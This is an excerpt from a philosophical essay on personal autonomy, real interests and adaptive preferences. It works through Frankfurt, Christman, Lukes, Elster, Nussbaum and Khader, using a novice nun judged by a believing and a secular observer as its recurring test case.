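Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, thought that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options throughout her life, not just one acceptable alternative at the moment of choice. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and can't climb out. The man has enough food, but he can decide only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagined a woman on a desert island whom a fierce animal hunts day and night. All of her decisions are momentous, because a mistake would kill her, and she never has time to think about anything else. Neither person has an adequate range of options, though nobody is interfering with them.

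Having a hundred ways to scratch his ear would not help the man in the pit. *Autonomy and Options* argues that the quality of a set of options depends both on how well they fit the person's own outlook and on how good they really are. It also describes "enticing" options, such as the song of the Sirens, which can draw people down paths they had not wished to take. The secular observer may see the convent as an enticing option, while the believer might see the town's eligible bachelors that way.

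Observers also disagree about whether bad options help make a range adequate. Raz thought autonomy didn't require immoral options, while *Autonomy and Options* argues that some people may need them. Either way, somebody has to decide which options are bad. *Autonomy and Options* also assumes that living autonomously means continuing to make one's own decisions. On that view, a woman can limit her future by marrying and still live autonomously, provided she keeps enough options afterwards. The believer will say that the convent leaves the novice enough, since she can still teach, nurse, study and pray, but the secular observer will object that she has to take a vow of obedience.

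### How far agreement can reach

Both observers think that starving is unacceptable, so if Olsaretti's standard stops at basic needs, they can agree about the hungry worker and about a woman who enters a convent only to eat, without falling back on Steiner's locked gate. But then they can't say that a woman was forced if she enters because she would otherwise spend forty years keeping house for a brother who despises her. If they raise the standard high enough to include her, they will have to decide whether a lonely life is unacceptable, and then whether a life without prayer is.

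They could also leave out the word "acceptable" and ask what the novice would have done if she had had a particular alternative, such as a job, a flat of her own or a kinder brother. Each observer could list alternatives, and sometimes they could find out by offering her one, such as the job. Colburn (2020), in *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying*, argues that adding an option can make a person's other choices voluntary even if she doesn't want it, so the offer might do her some good even if she turns it down. If she would enter the convent given any alternative on either list, neither observer has much reason to say that a lack of alternatives forced her into it. If she would have taken the job, they will at least agree about that, though the secular observer will then say that poverty drove her into the convent and the believer may say that God used poverty to lead her there.

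## Can autonomy be defined by a person's relation to her own desires?

An observer who can't decide whether the novice's alternatives were good enough could look instead at her desire to enter the convent. She might welcome that desire as her own, or she might experience it as a compulsion she wants to be rid of. Several philosophers define autonomy by how a person relates to her desires, whatever those desires are for. On such an account, a woman can be autonomous in wanting to obey, and an observer should be able to find out whether she is autonomous without having any opinion about obedience.

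### Desires about desires

The best-known version of this idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. Frankfurt distinguishes *first-order* desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from *second-order* desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict has conflicting first-order desires to take the drug and to stay off it, and a second-order desire to act on the desire to stay off it. When he takes the drug anyway, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have, according to a set of notes from Pomona College.

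Frankfurt calls a creature that has no such preferences among its desires a *wanton*. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes him as saying that a wanton "does not care about his will". He counted animals and very young children as wantons, which would include Clara Davis's infants. They were too young to have picked up other people's tastes, but also too young to have any view of their own appetites, so the boy who drank the cod liver oil had no desire either to want it or not to want it. By the time a child is old enough to have opinions about her desires, other people have had years to shape those opinions.

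The two observers can apply Frankfurt's test by asking the novice how she feels about her own desires. If she wants to obey the superior, is glad that she wants to, and would be sorry if the desire faded, both observers should agree that she passes. Frankfurt doesn't require her preference to rest on a moral judgment, so the secular observer can't fail her for holding moral views that the observer rejects.

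Kauppinen's *The Social Dimension of Autonomy* describes two objections. One is that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the person's own view. The novice might want to want obedience because she enjoys picturing herself as a saint, and she might be ashamed of that vanity. If her second-order desire is hers only when she endorses it too, she needs a third-order desire, then a fourth, without end.

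Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress with the idea of *wholeheartedness*, on which a person who stands behind a desire without reservation need not consult a higher one. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reads Frankfurt's strongest language about wholeheartedness as an answer to the regress rather than a description of how people normally exercise their autonomy. That reading seems more charitable, because most people have mixed feelings about their jobs and their marriages, and a novice with a few doubts may have thought harder than one with none.

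The other objection is that a person's second-order desires may themselves come from training. A convent school could train a girl to want obedience and to be grateful for wanting it, and a secular school could train her to want independence and to be proud of wanting it. Gary Watson proposed asking whether a person's desires match her values. This deals with the vain novice, but it doesn't answer the objection about training, because schools teach values too.

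### Gerald Dworkin's willing slave

Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who defined liberty by an ideal society) added a condition about how a person came to endorse her desires, which he called *procedural independence*. An autonomous person must be able to reflect critically on her desires, and no one may have used manipulation, coercive persuasion or similar means to make her endorse them. Dworkin put no limit on where the reflection may lead, so someone who vows obedience can still be autonomous. "The autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner," he wrote, and he imagined someone who defines himself as a slave, approves of acting on other people's commands, and is autonomous in doing so.

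The observers would agree that lying to the novice spoils her independence. But suppose a sister had noticed years ago that the girl was lonely at school and invited her to spend weekends at the convent. The believer will call this friendship and the secular observer may call it manipulation, though he might not say the same of an accountancy firm that gives lonely students free dinners. Freyenhagen thinks nobody can define manipulation or coercive persuasion without relying on norms.

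A theorist could try replacing these words with a list of banned methods, such as lies, drugs and sleep deprivation. Interrogators use sleep deprivation to break a prisoner's resistance. But some nuns get up in the night to pray, and junior doctors do so to see patients, and both may be tired when they decide whether to stay. If the secular observer exempts the doctors because their work is useful, he has put his values back into the list.

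### Christman's test of history

The political philosopher John Christman, who started from the work of Frankfurt and Dworkin, developed the most detailed account of this kind. Quante quotes the five conditions from Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). They apply to one basic value or commitment at a time.

For the novice's commitment to obedience to count as autonomous, she must be competent to form intentions and act on it, which takes social, bodily and emotional skills as well as intellectual ones. She must also have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. The remaining requirements concern hypothetical reflection, which she may never actually carry out. If she reflected on the commitment at length, in a variety of conditions, and in light of the history that produced it, "adequately described", she must not then feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable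 story of her life. No "reflection-distorting factors" may constrain this reflection.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman explains that someone alienated from a trait wants to repudiate it, resists its effects and feels constricted by it as if by an outside force. Mixed feelings aren't enough, so the novice can have doubts without being alienated. He gives the example of a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But someone can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out, and Christman cares only about whether she accepts the result.

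Christman's first historical account, from 1991, was different. Kauppinen reports that Christman then asked whether the person would have resisted the process that shaped her if she had reflected on it as it happened. The later version is easier to apply to anything learned in early childhood, because it is hard to say what a three-year-old would have resisted if she had been able to reflect.

On Christman's account, a woman can be autonomous even if her faith defines her so completely that she can't imagine losing it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* points out that he requires neither the psychological ability to give up one's commitments nor the opportunity to live differently.

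It is less clear that the two observers would reach the same verdict. Suppose the novice's brother died when she was eight, and a nun told her that her prayers would help his soul. She has prayed for him every day since, and she first felt called to the convent during those prayers. The believer might say that the nun comforted a grieving child by giving her something to do for her brother. The secular observer might say that the nun used a child's grief to recruit her. As with the two films about the convent, the novice may embrace her vocation under one description and recoil from it under the other. A bare list of events (he died in March, the nun spoke to her in April) would avoid both descriptions, but it would probably be inadequate because it would leave out why the conversation mattered.

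Christman's examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, torture, and intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas. The observers could agree on those. He also includes an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to question things and reach "minimally independent conclusions". The secular observer will say that the novice had that sort of education. The believer can answer that her teachers set her to read Augustine, who questioned nearly everything, and that a conclusion is no less hers because her teachers share it. To apply Christman's standard, someone has to decide how much independence is enough. His requirement of minimally accurate information raises the same problem if one observer thinks that the central fact of the novice's life is an illusion.

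Quante asks whose standards govern the imagined reflection. If they are the novice's own, sufficiently thorough training will survive the reflection, because it shaped those standards too. If they are general standards of rational or normal reflection, they may no longer have much to do with her. He also finds it unclear how much alienation is too much, and doubts that a person is less autonomous because she dislikes one of her own traits, since judging oneself harshly is a way of exercising autonomy.

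Even requiring reflection may not be neutral. Christman himself describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been rethinking the value of her relationship and her commitment to it. Her partner is unlikely to be reassured, even if she adds that she is now more committed than ever. A believer may likewise suspect that a novice who spends months examining her vocation has already weakened it. It helps that Christman only asks what would happen if the novice reflected. But in that hypothetical case, she might lose her vocation because of the examining itself rather than anything she found.

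Quante himself suggests giving up on a complete list of conditions, treating adults as autonomous by default, and expecting anyone who doubts a particular person's autonomy to give sufficient reasons. This at least puts the burden on the observer, but it leaves open what counts as a sufficient reason, and the observers would probably raise different challenges.

### The deferential wife

Critics of these accounts usually turn to a woman the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in a 1973 essay for *Women's Liberation*, a special issue of The Monist. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to another city for his job, giving little weight to the friends she leaves behind. She agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud because she does it well. She seldom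 develops values or interests of her own, and she ranks any that she does develop below her husband's.

Hill asked what is wrong with servility when the servile person sacrifices only her own interests. As Hill (2012) summarises in *Self-respect reconsidered*, his answer was that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being, either because she doesn't know about them or because she values them too little. This is a criticism of her self-respect, and it would take a further argument to show that her desires are not her own.

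By Frankfurt's test, the desires of Hill's deferential wife are autonomous, since she is glad to have them. Gerald Dworkin would need to know how she came to be glad, which Hill's description leaves out. Christman would ask whether she would reject her deference after reflecting on where it came from. But if she has hardly any values of her own, it isn't clear what standards she would use to judge it, and she may find nothing wrong with deferring to her husband because she has adopted his view.

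Hill's description could fit two rather different women. Imagine that the husband comes home from a lecture one evening and announces that wives ought to run their own lives. One woman argues with him, because she has believed since girlhood that a wife should serve, and she isn't going to drop the belief because he has. The other agrees with him at once and asks what he would like her to do. The first is following a conviction of her own, though we may dislike it, whereas the second has no conviction apart from his. The believer and the secular observer could both see the difference. They could run the same check on the novice by asking what she would do if the superior lost her faith and ordered the sisters to stop praying. (The check doesn't reveal how the first woman got her conviction, so a critic who worries about that will still be worried.)

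### Asking for more than endorsement

Some philosophers conclude that an autonomous person needs particular values, attitudes or social standing. The strongest of these *substantive accounts* restrict what a person can autonomously want. Natalie Stoljar argued in 2000 for what she calls the feminist intuition, that choices people make because of oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. Daventry (2020) explains in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that the deferential wife would lack autonomy on Stoljar's account, because she is motivated by false norms of womanhood that tie a woman's worth to pleasing men.

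Anyone who already knows which norms are false can use Stoljar's account to judge whether a person is autonomous. But someone who thinks that wives should serve their husbands will use the same account to conclude that a wife who does so is autonomous. Stoljar may well be right about the norms, and the account could be correct without being neutral, but it can't help two people who disagree about those norms.

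Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances. An autonomous woman has the actual power to run her own life, an adequate range of options, and enough control to keep that power even if others tried to take it away. The deferential wife might not be autonomous if her husband could stop her from leaving, however content she was to stay. A nun might not be either, if the superior controls her money and movements. The observers would still argue over what counts as "adequate", but they could check who controls the keys and the bank account without discussing whether either woman is wasting her life.

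Other requirements are weaker because they forbid no particular choice. Paul Benson uses a character based on the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband convinces his wife that she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, a doctor she trusts agrees. She can still reason well, and given the evidence she has, she would accept how she came to distrust her own reasoning. Benson thinks she lacks autonomy anyway, because she no longer regards herself as competent and worthy to answer to other people for what she does. On his account, other people's opinion of her affects her autonomy only by changing her opinion of herself.

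The gaslit wife is a strong case because anyone can see what has gone wrong without holding a view about marriage. A convent sister who has learned to distrust her own judgment is a harder case, because she may sound like the wife in the film to a secular observer and humble to a believer. Benson could ask whether the sister would answer for her decision to trust her superior instead of herself. If she says she would and gives her reasons, her humility about everything else needn't count against her autonomy.

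Andrea Westlund centres her account on this readiness to answer, requiring an autonomous person to be prepared to respond when others challenge her commitments. The wife who argues with her husband meets this requirement, but the wife who merely agrees with him probably doesn't. Westlund accepts that a woman may defend a life of deference on religious grounds. The observers could easily agree about whether the novice responds to challenges, but they might disagree about what counts as a response. If she says "because God asks it of me", the believer has heard her deepest reason, while the secular observer may think she is refusing to discuss it further.

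Sigurdur Kristinsson, who called in 2000 for a "weakly substantive" account, pointed out that, according to his opponents, the content of a desire or value *never* suffices to show that nobody could act on it autonomously. A single exception would refute this. The most likely candidate is the desire to stop governing oneself altogether, which may be why these papers discuss slaves so often. Kauppinen mentions philosophers who say that an autonomous person must care about remaining autonomous. The believer could accept this and say that the novice governs herself every time she chooses to keep her vow, but the secular observer would consider that too loose a use of the word "governs".

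### Is it disrespectful to call someone non-autonomous?

Defenders of content-neutral accounts often answer that substantive accounts are insulting to the people they classify as lacking autonomy. Marilyn Friedman argues that if the two kinds of account are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the content-neutral one, because a demanding ideal will lead people to see more of their neighbours as "failures at personhood". Christman considers a woman who has accepted a subservient position out of sincere and reflective religious devotion, with nothing wrong with her reasoning. He says that denying her autonomy amounts to silencing her. Diana Meyers adds that value-laden accounts make women who already suffer injustice responsible for fighting it, since they would have to find ways around oppressive institutions to count as autonomous.

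Daventry replies that nobody thinks a moral theory is disrespectful just because it implies that some people have acted wrongly. If these women are not autonomous, it isn't obviously an insult to say so, and if they are, the substantive accounts are mistaken. Critics can use disrespect as evidence against an account only if they know whom it would be wrong to exclude before they know what autonomy is.

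Much of the worry is about interference, because Christman wants autonomy to identify the people whom the state must not overrule for their own good. Daventry answers by separating the authority to govern one's life from success in governing it. The capacity to govern oneself may be enough for the authority. One could then say that the deferential wife doesn't govern her own life, but that nobody else may govern it for her. As for Meyers's point, those who cause oppression or benefit from it have at least as strong a duty to fight it as the women who suffer it.

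Daventry's distinction removes most of the threat in theory. It would probably be harder to maintain in practice, because a social worker who reads "not autonomous" in a file may not know that the author meant it in the harmless sense.

The appeal to respect also affects how neutral the content-neutral accounts are. Friedman would use it to choose between definitions, so her choice depends partly on whom she wants people to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must imply that most adults are autonomous, setting aside those with debilitating pathologies or in oppressive conditions. These are good ethical reasons to require little for autonomy. But anyone who adjusts the requirements until the right people count as autonomous is choosing a definition by its results, which is what substantive theorists are accused of doing.

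### Freyenhagen's taxonomy

So far this dispute has assumed that accounts of autonomy are either content-neutral or substantive. Freyenhagen thinks this division is confused, because philosophers use "content-neutral" in at least three senses. In the first, a neutral account rules out no *decision*, so a person could autonomously choose even slavery. John Stuart Mill was not neutral in this sense, since he denied that anyone could freely sell himself into slavery. In the second, a neutral account rules out no *reason* for a decision. On one modern reading, Kant held that nobody can autonomously kill himself to escape physical pain, which leaves open whether he could do it for another reason. In the third and most demanding sense, a neutral account contains no norms at all, even in its description of the abilities that an autonomous person needs.

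Freyenhagen argues that no account can meet this last standard. People can do critical reflection badly, so any account that requires it needs a standard for doing it well. Procedures also carry norms. Trial by jury and trial by combat are both procedures, and people don't choose between them on procedural grounds alone. Christman concedes something similar about the word "constraint", which he says "presupposes a range of normal (and perhaps morally valued) action types".

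Freyenhagen therefore sorts accounts by where their norms operate. A *directly substantive* account, such as Stoljar's, restricts which decisions or reasons can count as autonomous. An *indirectly substantive* account leaves these open but builds norms into the abilities or procedures it requires. Benson's account is of this second kind, as are Gerald Dworkin's and Christman's, although Dworkin and Christman call theirs content-neutral. Frankfurt's original test comes closest to having no norms, because whether someone wants to want something is a psychological fact. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the girl who came to love obedience by herself from the one whose school trained her to love it.

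A defender of neutrality might reply that the remaining norms concern good thinking rather than good living. Freyenhagen answers that reasonable people disagree about standards of evidence too. He adds that a religious community that values passivity before God might object more to compulsory deliberation than to a rule that nobody can autonomously agree to debt bondage, which hardly anybody wants to do anyway. (Courts face a related problem when they treat mental disorder as a distorting factor.)

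His argument works better against value-free definitions than against value-neutral ones. For example, he objects to Christman's ban on manifest inconsistencies by citing a man who ought both to care for his ailing mother and to join the resistance, and St Paul, whose decisions contradicted what he had believed as Saul. But the man has two duties he can't both carry out, which is different from believing a contradiction, and Paul changed his mind. Neither example counts against a rule that forbids believing two plainly contradictory things at the same time. That rule is still a norm, but the believer and the secular observer could both accept it, though they might disagree about how it applies to the Trinity.

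### Neutral about what she wants

Content-neutrality doesn't guarantee value-neutrality. Christman's account doesn't rule out any desire, yet the observers can apply it to the same events in the novice's childhood and disagree because one interprets those events as comfort and the other as recruitment. They would agree more under a crude rule that nobody who has vowed obedience is autonomous, but that rule, like the earlier one about following orders, would hold nuns to an ideal they have rejected.

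Content-neutrality does stop both observers from treating what a woman wants as proof that she lacks autonomy. Each has to find something wrong instead with how she came to want it or how she would reflect on it. That is an improvement because the other can then ask for evidence, such as what the nun said to the girl after her brother died.

An observer who still dislikes the choice can look for a distorting factor in the person's upbringing, just as he could with Maslow's list of exceptions. One way to test his judgment is to compare the novice with a girl whose atheist parents taught her from the age of three never to kneel to anybody, and who now can't imagine doing so. If he thinks the convent school distorted the novice's reflection, he should be able to explain, without relying on the claim that the atheist parents were right, why they didn't distort their daughter's.

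## Can a person's interests differ from her wants without the theorist deciding what they are?

Some political theorists think that companies, parties and social classes shape the wants of millions of people, much as a convent school shapes those of its pupils, and that these people then put up with arrangements that harm them. A theorist who believes this needs an idea of people's *real interests*, meaning what is good for them even where it differs from what they say they want. She also needs a way to identify those interests without simply consulting her own opinions.

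### Power over what people want

In *Power*, Lukes (2005) describes how American political scientists argued about power in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations, and measured power by who got their way when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep a dispute from reaching the council. But under pressure from their critics, they accepted that if a researcher finds no conflict, open or hidden, she has to treat the consensus as genuine.

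The British social theorist Steven Lukes rejected that last step in the 1974 first edition of his book. He argued that people may have no complaint because somebody has shaped what they want. He asked whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires one wants them to have (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013).

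Yet people shape each other's desires all the time. A mother who teaches her son to love reading has given him a new desire, and nobody accuses her of dominating him. In 1974 Lukes defined power in terms of interests: A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By this definition, a tobacco company that makes the boy want to smoke by making smoking look glamorous exercises power over him, and his mother doesn't. But to apply the definition, somebody has to know that reading is good for him and smoking isn't, and they can't find this out by asking him what he wants, because he wants both.

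Lukes distinguished three views of interests and acknowledged that the choice among them is partly moral and political. On the liberal view, people's interests are whatever they actually want. The reformist view also counts wants they have had to conceal. On his own radical view, people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against their interests. As a safeguard, he left it to B, rather than A or the theorist, to determine B's interests by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A's power.

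### Clean air in Gary

Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, made this safeguard more definite. One policy is more in a person's real interest than another if, after experiencing the results of both, she would choose the results of the first for herself.

The test works quite well on the case Lukes used most, from Matthew Crenson's book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air in the 1940s. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated it. For years the company hardly needed to say anything about pollution, because people who might have raised the subject could guess how it would react. East Chicago had several steel companies, none of them as dominant.

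If a Gary steelworker spent a year under each policy, one with filters on the mill's chimneys and one without, and nothing else changed, he would presumably choose the year in which he coughed less. So would nearly anyone, whatever their religion or politics. Lukes relied on this when he said that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned. He explicitly added the assumption that controlling pollution doesn't necessarily put people out of work.

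The result depends heavily on that assumption. If U.S. Steel would have answered a strict law by moving production elsewhere, the worker has to compare a year of clean air on unemployment benefits with a year of smoke and wages. If he chose the smoke, as he might well do, it would be in his interest by Connolly's test, and an observer who cares mainly about health would have to accept that. The test therefore keeps the observer from substituting his own priorities for the worker's. But the observer still decides which two outcomes the worker compares, and he can get the answer he likes by leaving out the layoffs or exaggerating them.

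East Chicago is an imperfect natural experiment that shows what similar people did when no single company dominated their town. A town with several employers can survive losing one, but Gary might not have survived losing U.S. Steel. The people of Gary may therefore have kept quiet because they had more to lose, rather than because anyone had shaped their wants.

In a list that Lukes reprints, the sociologist Charles Tilly gives reasons why people go along with arrangements that hurt them. They may be resisting in secret, getting enough in return, or pursuing things such as esteem that happen to tie them into the system. They may be unaware of their true interests. Force and habit may hold them in place, or rebellion may require too great a sacrifice. Tilly's last entry is "all of the above". Only the explanation that people are unaware of their interests requires the theorist to say that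 they want the wrong things. A Gary resident who hated the smoke and feared losing his job knew what was good for him. We can't tell from silence at council meetings which explanation is right, but we might have learned a lot from a secret ballot in 1955.

### What would they want if nobody had influenced them?

In a 1976 critique of Lukes, Alan Bradshaw asked what happens once A's power is gone. If U.S. Steel lost its hold on Gary, the residents would still listen to their priests, unions, newspapers and spouses. What they then wanted might reflect the power of C or D instead of their own interests. Removing C and D as well, and continuing until nobody influences anybody, runs into the trouble Maslow had when he tried to exclude the effects of culture.

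Lukes could answer that he needs only independence from A. To find out how U.S. Steel affected people's wants, we ask what they would have wanted without the company, with everybody else still in place. That seems a sensible way to measure the company's influence, but it doesn't show what was good for the residents. Suppose that without the convent school the novice would have followed her aunt into a bank. Then the school influenced her, but her aunt would have influenced her too, and the comparison doesn't show that the bank would have been better for her.

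Ted Benton raised a related problem in 1981. People have different preferences in different imagined circumstances, so whoever chooses the circumstances also decides what people's interests are. He also described what he called the paradox of emancipation, which faces socialists who want workers to free themselves but believe that the existing order has distorted what workers want. If the socialists respect the workers' present wants, nothing changes, but if they act on the wants that the workers ought to have, the workers haven't freed themselves.

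Some theorists ask for ideal circumstances instead. The Frankfurt School demanded both perfect knowledge and optimal conditions. Following the philosopher Raymond Geuss, *A Theory of True Interests in the Work of Amartya Sen* (1999) points out that each is hard to achieve without the other, so nobody could ever start. The article favors smaller questions that people can discuss with the person concerned. Suppose a fasting nun and a starving beggar have both gone without food since yesterday. We ask what each would do if somebody put a meal in front of her. The beggar would eat and the nun wouldn't, and both our observers can agree on that without imagining either woman as somebody else.

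Lukes also suggested looking for evidence in what people actually do when a system of power weakens or when they get a chance to escape it. By the official account, India's untouchables accepted the caste system, yet many of them converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised a way out of it. The conversions are good evidence against that account, but they don't show what the untouchables would want if no one influenced them, since the converts had new religious leaders. A religious believer could cite similar evidence from people who filled the churches after an atheist government fell.

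Adam Przeworski doubted that mistakes about interests explain much. In a passage Lukes quotes, he wrote that a few individuals can be mistaken but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". He argued that workers accept capitalism because they can improve their material conditions within it. He may be right about wages, but his general claim about delusions is too strong, because tens of millions of people once smoked believing it did them no harm.

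Another reply to Lukes's critics is that people are not the final authority on themselves. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, denies that agents have privileged access to their own reasons, so an outsider may be able to explain why somebody acquiesces in her own domination even if she can't. That seems true of most of us sometimes. But an outsider who can explain why a woman stays in a convent may still be a bad judge of whether she should.

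In the second edition, Lukes said he had been wrong to define power as acting against someone's interests, because people also use power over others to benefit them, and he had defined only domination. He had also written as if each person had a single set of interests, whereas a Gary steelworker has an interest in clean air, in his wages and perhaps in a house that will be worth nothing if the mill closes. He denied that there is a definitive list of real interests that could settle moral disputes, and held that what a researcher counts as real interests depends on what she is trying to explain and by what method, both of which she has to justify. He has nevertheless continued to defend the idea of real interests, as the interviewer remarks in *When and how is power visible in politics?*, an interview for the IWM, a research institute in Vienna.

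An epidemiologist can accept this. She can say that she is studying health and treat clean air as a real interest for that purpose without misleading anyone. Stating a purpose helps our two observers less, because each would state a different one.

### The fox and the grapes

If nobody can say what people would want if they were free of all power, a theorist might look for a particular fault in the wants they have. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, described one in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, a preference shaped by his narrow range of options.

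Everybody's wants depend somewhat on what they can get, so Elster needed to say what is wrong with the way the fox's wants change. Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, explains that for Elster the change must happen "behind the back" of the person, who doesn't know that her lack of options caused it. Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. He also thought that people like the fox tend to disparage what they can't have, while character planners tend to learn to appreciate what they can.

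Suppose a girl, Clare, wants to be a priest. At twelve she learns that her Church ordains only men. By eighteen she says she would rather be a nun, and would turn down the priesthood if a bishop offered it. If this change happened without her noticing, Elster would call her preference adaptive. If she saw that the priesthood was closed to her and worked for years to love convent life, he would call it character planning. A believer and a secular observer can both use this distinction without appealing to their views of the Church. They may still guess differently about how Clare's preference changed, because she can't tell them about a change she didn't notice.

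An example in Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) shows why the bishop's offer matters. A teenager would most like to compose great music, then to do philosophy, and lastly to practise law. She discovers that she lacks the talent for composing and becomes a philosopher. Her preferences haven't adapted, since she always preferred philosophy to law. They adapt only if she comes to prefer philosophy to *composing*, so that she would now refuse the talent if offered it. Similarly, if Clare would still rather be a priest and has settled for the convent, her preferences haven't adapted, and she knows she is making the best of things.

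Enoch also explains why the fox's reasoning is odd. If someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to believe it but no evidence that it was true. Likewise, the fox feels better for thinking the grapes sour, but his being unable to reach them is no evidence of how they taste. Enoch thinks such preferences are irrational in one respect, but that changing them may still be sensible.

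Elster's test can give strange results. Imagine a woman who learns at thirty that she can't have children. She grieves, and then over ten years she grows fond of a life of travel and quiet evenings, until she wouldn't swap it for a family. Her lack of options caused this change without her deciding on it or noticing it, so by Elster's test her preference is defective, though most people would say she had recovered. Donald Bruckner's 2009 paper *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* argued that many such preferences are rational and worth acting on, and proposed to tell the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them.

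The test also passes some preferences that look much worse. Drawing on cases that the philosopher Serene Khader reported, Enoch discusses a woman in a community where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. Suppose she once resented this, saw that she couldn't change it, and engaged in character planning by deliberately teaching herself to want to eat last. If instead she has never wanted anything else, she has no earlier desire to lose, so she isn't much like the fox either. Bruckner's condition may not rule out her preference, because she may endorse it as wholeheartedly as the deferential wife endorses hers.

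What bothers people about this woman is that she is starving, and Elster's test takes no notice of that.

### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of ten *capabilities*, things that every person should have a real opportunity to do or be. Karavolas lists them as life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. For Nussbaum, a preference is suspect if someone has learned to be content without one of these because she never had it.

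Two of Nussbaum's examples are Indian women. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought this was a woman's lot. Jayamma accepted doing heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, with no chance of promotion. The economist Amartya Sen adds a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the worst-fed people in the country, but only 2.5 percent of those surveyed described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

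Karavolas doubts that the widows had adaptive preferences, because they didn't prefer being ill. They were wrong about how ill they were, and a doctor could have told them. If a widow asked for more food after hearing the diagnosis, nothing was wrong with her wants.

Harriet Baber raised a broader version of this doubt in 2007. A person chooses among whole packages, and taking one doesn't show that she likes everything in it. Jayamma took the low-paid kiln job because the alternative was no job. Before we say that she prefers low pay, we should ask whether she would refuse a man's wage if the owner offered it. If she would accept it, the fault lies with the owner, not with her desires. Baber thought many of the standard examples would turn out like this.

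Both observers can easily use Baber's question, because they don't need a list of capabilities to offer Jayamma a rise. The question can also prevent harm. Enoch makes a similar point about a woman who becomes a Mormon's third wife because the alternative in her community is to stay single. If an official calls her preference adaptive and forbids the marriage but does nothing else, he takes away her best option. But Baber's question doesn't deal with everyone, because some people would refuse the offer. The hungry wife, for example, may give the extra plate to her son.

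Nussbaum can say plainly that food is good and that the woman lacks it. She presents her list of capabilities as a moral basis for politics, not as free of values, and hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can accept it for that purpose. Because the list consists of opportunities, a woman with plenty of food may choose to fast, and a nun who could have married may stay celibate, without losing a capability.

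So the observers might agree about the novice's situation on the day she applied. Agreement is harder after she takes her vows. Nussbaum counts holding property as part of controlling one's environment, and planning one's own life as part of practical reason. The secular observer will say that a sister who owns nothing and goes where the superior sends her has permanently lost these opportunities. The believer will answer that she uses them every day by keeping to a plan she made herself. He may also notice that play has its own entry on Nussbaum's list, while worship appears only as part of other entries.

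### Khader's definition

Enoch took the example of the hungry wife from Khader's work, and she has her own account of what is wrong in such cases. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader defines *inappropriately* adaptive preferences by three features. They are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed them under conditions that were bad for it, and we can expect that the person might be persuaded to change them if she examined them and lived under better conditions.

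The word "inappropriately" excludes the childless woman's preference for quiet evenings, because she is flourishing. The hungry wife fits the definition if she would probably eat properly once food was plentiful and nobody thought less of her for it. Clare probably doesn't fit, because nuns on the whole eat, sleep and have friends. Even if the secular observer thinks her life is a waste, he would have to make the much bolder claim that it falls below a *basic* level of flourishing for the definition to apply.

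Khader acknowledges that her account depends on a view of what is good for people. She deliberately keeps that view thin and rather vague, and thinks people from different cultures should work it out together. A vague standard is easy to agree on, but it gives clear answers mainly where people already agreed. Khader more or less intends this, because she is writing for development workers who have to decide whether to question a woman's choice at all, and she would like them not to question most choices. Even when they are suspicious of a choice, she wants them to talk to the woman and learn how she sees it before they change anything.

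Like Maslow's prediction about growth, the expectation that people would change their minds under better conditions tempts its defenders to explain away contrary evidence. If the wife still eats last after five years of full granaries, a development worker can always say that the conditions are not yet good enough. But Khader's definition lets him test the expectation if he writes down beforehand what would count as better conditions, such as a reliable harvest, her own ration card and a year in which no one scolded her for taking a full plate. If she has all that and still prefers to go hungry, the expectation has failed. He can still hold the medical opinion, probably a correct one, that she ought to eat, but he no longer has grounds for saying that she would agree with him.

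### Does injustice spoil a preference?

Enoch wants to explain why the hungry wife's preference seems not to be her own, even if she endorses it completely, and he doesn't think the answer lies in what she wants. A woman in a community with no such custom might go short of food purely out of love for her husband, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the good one still wouldn't be hers.

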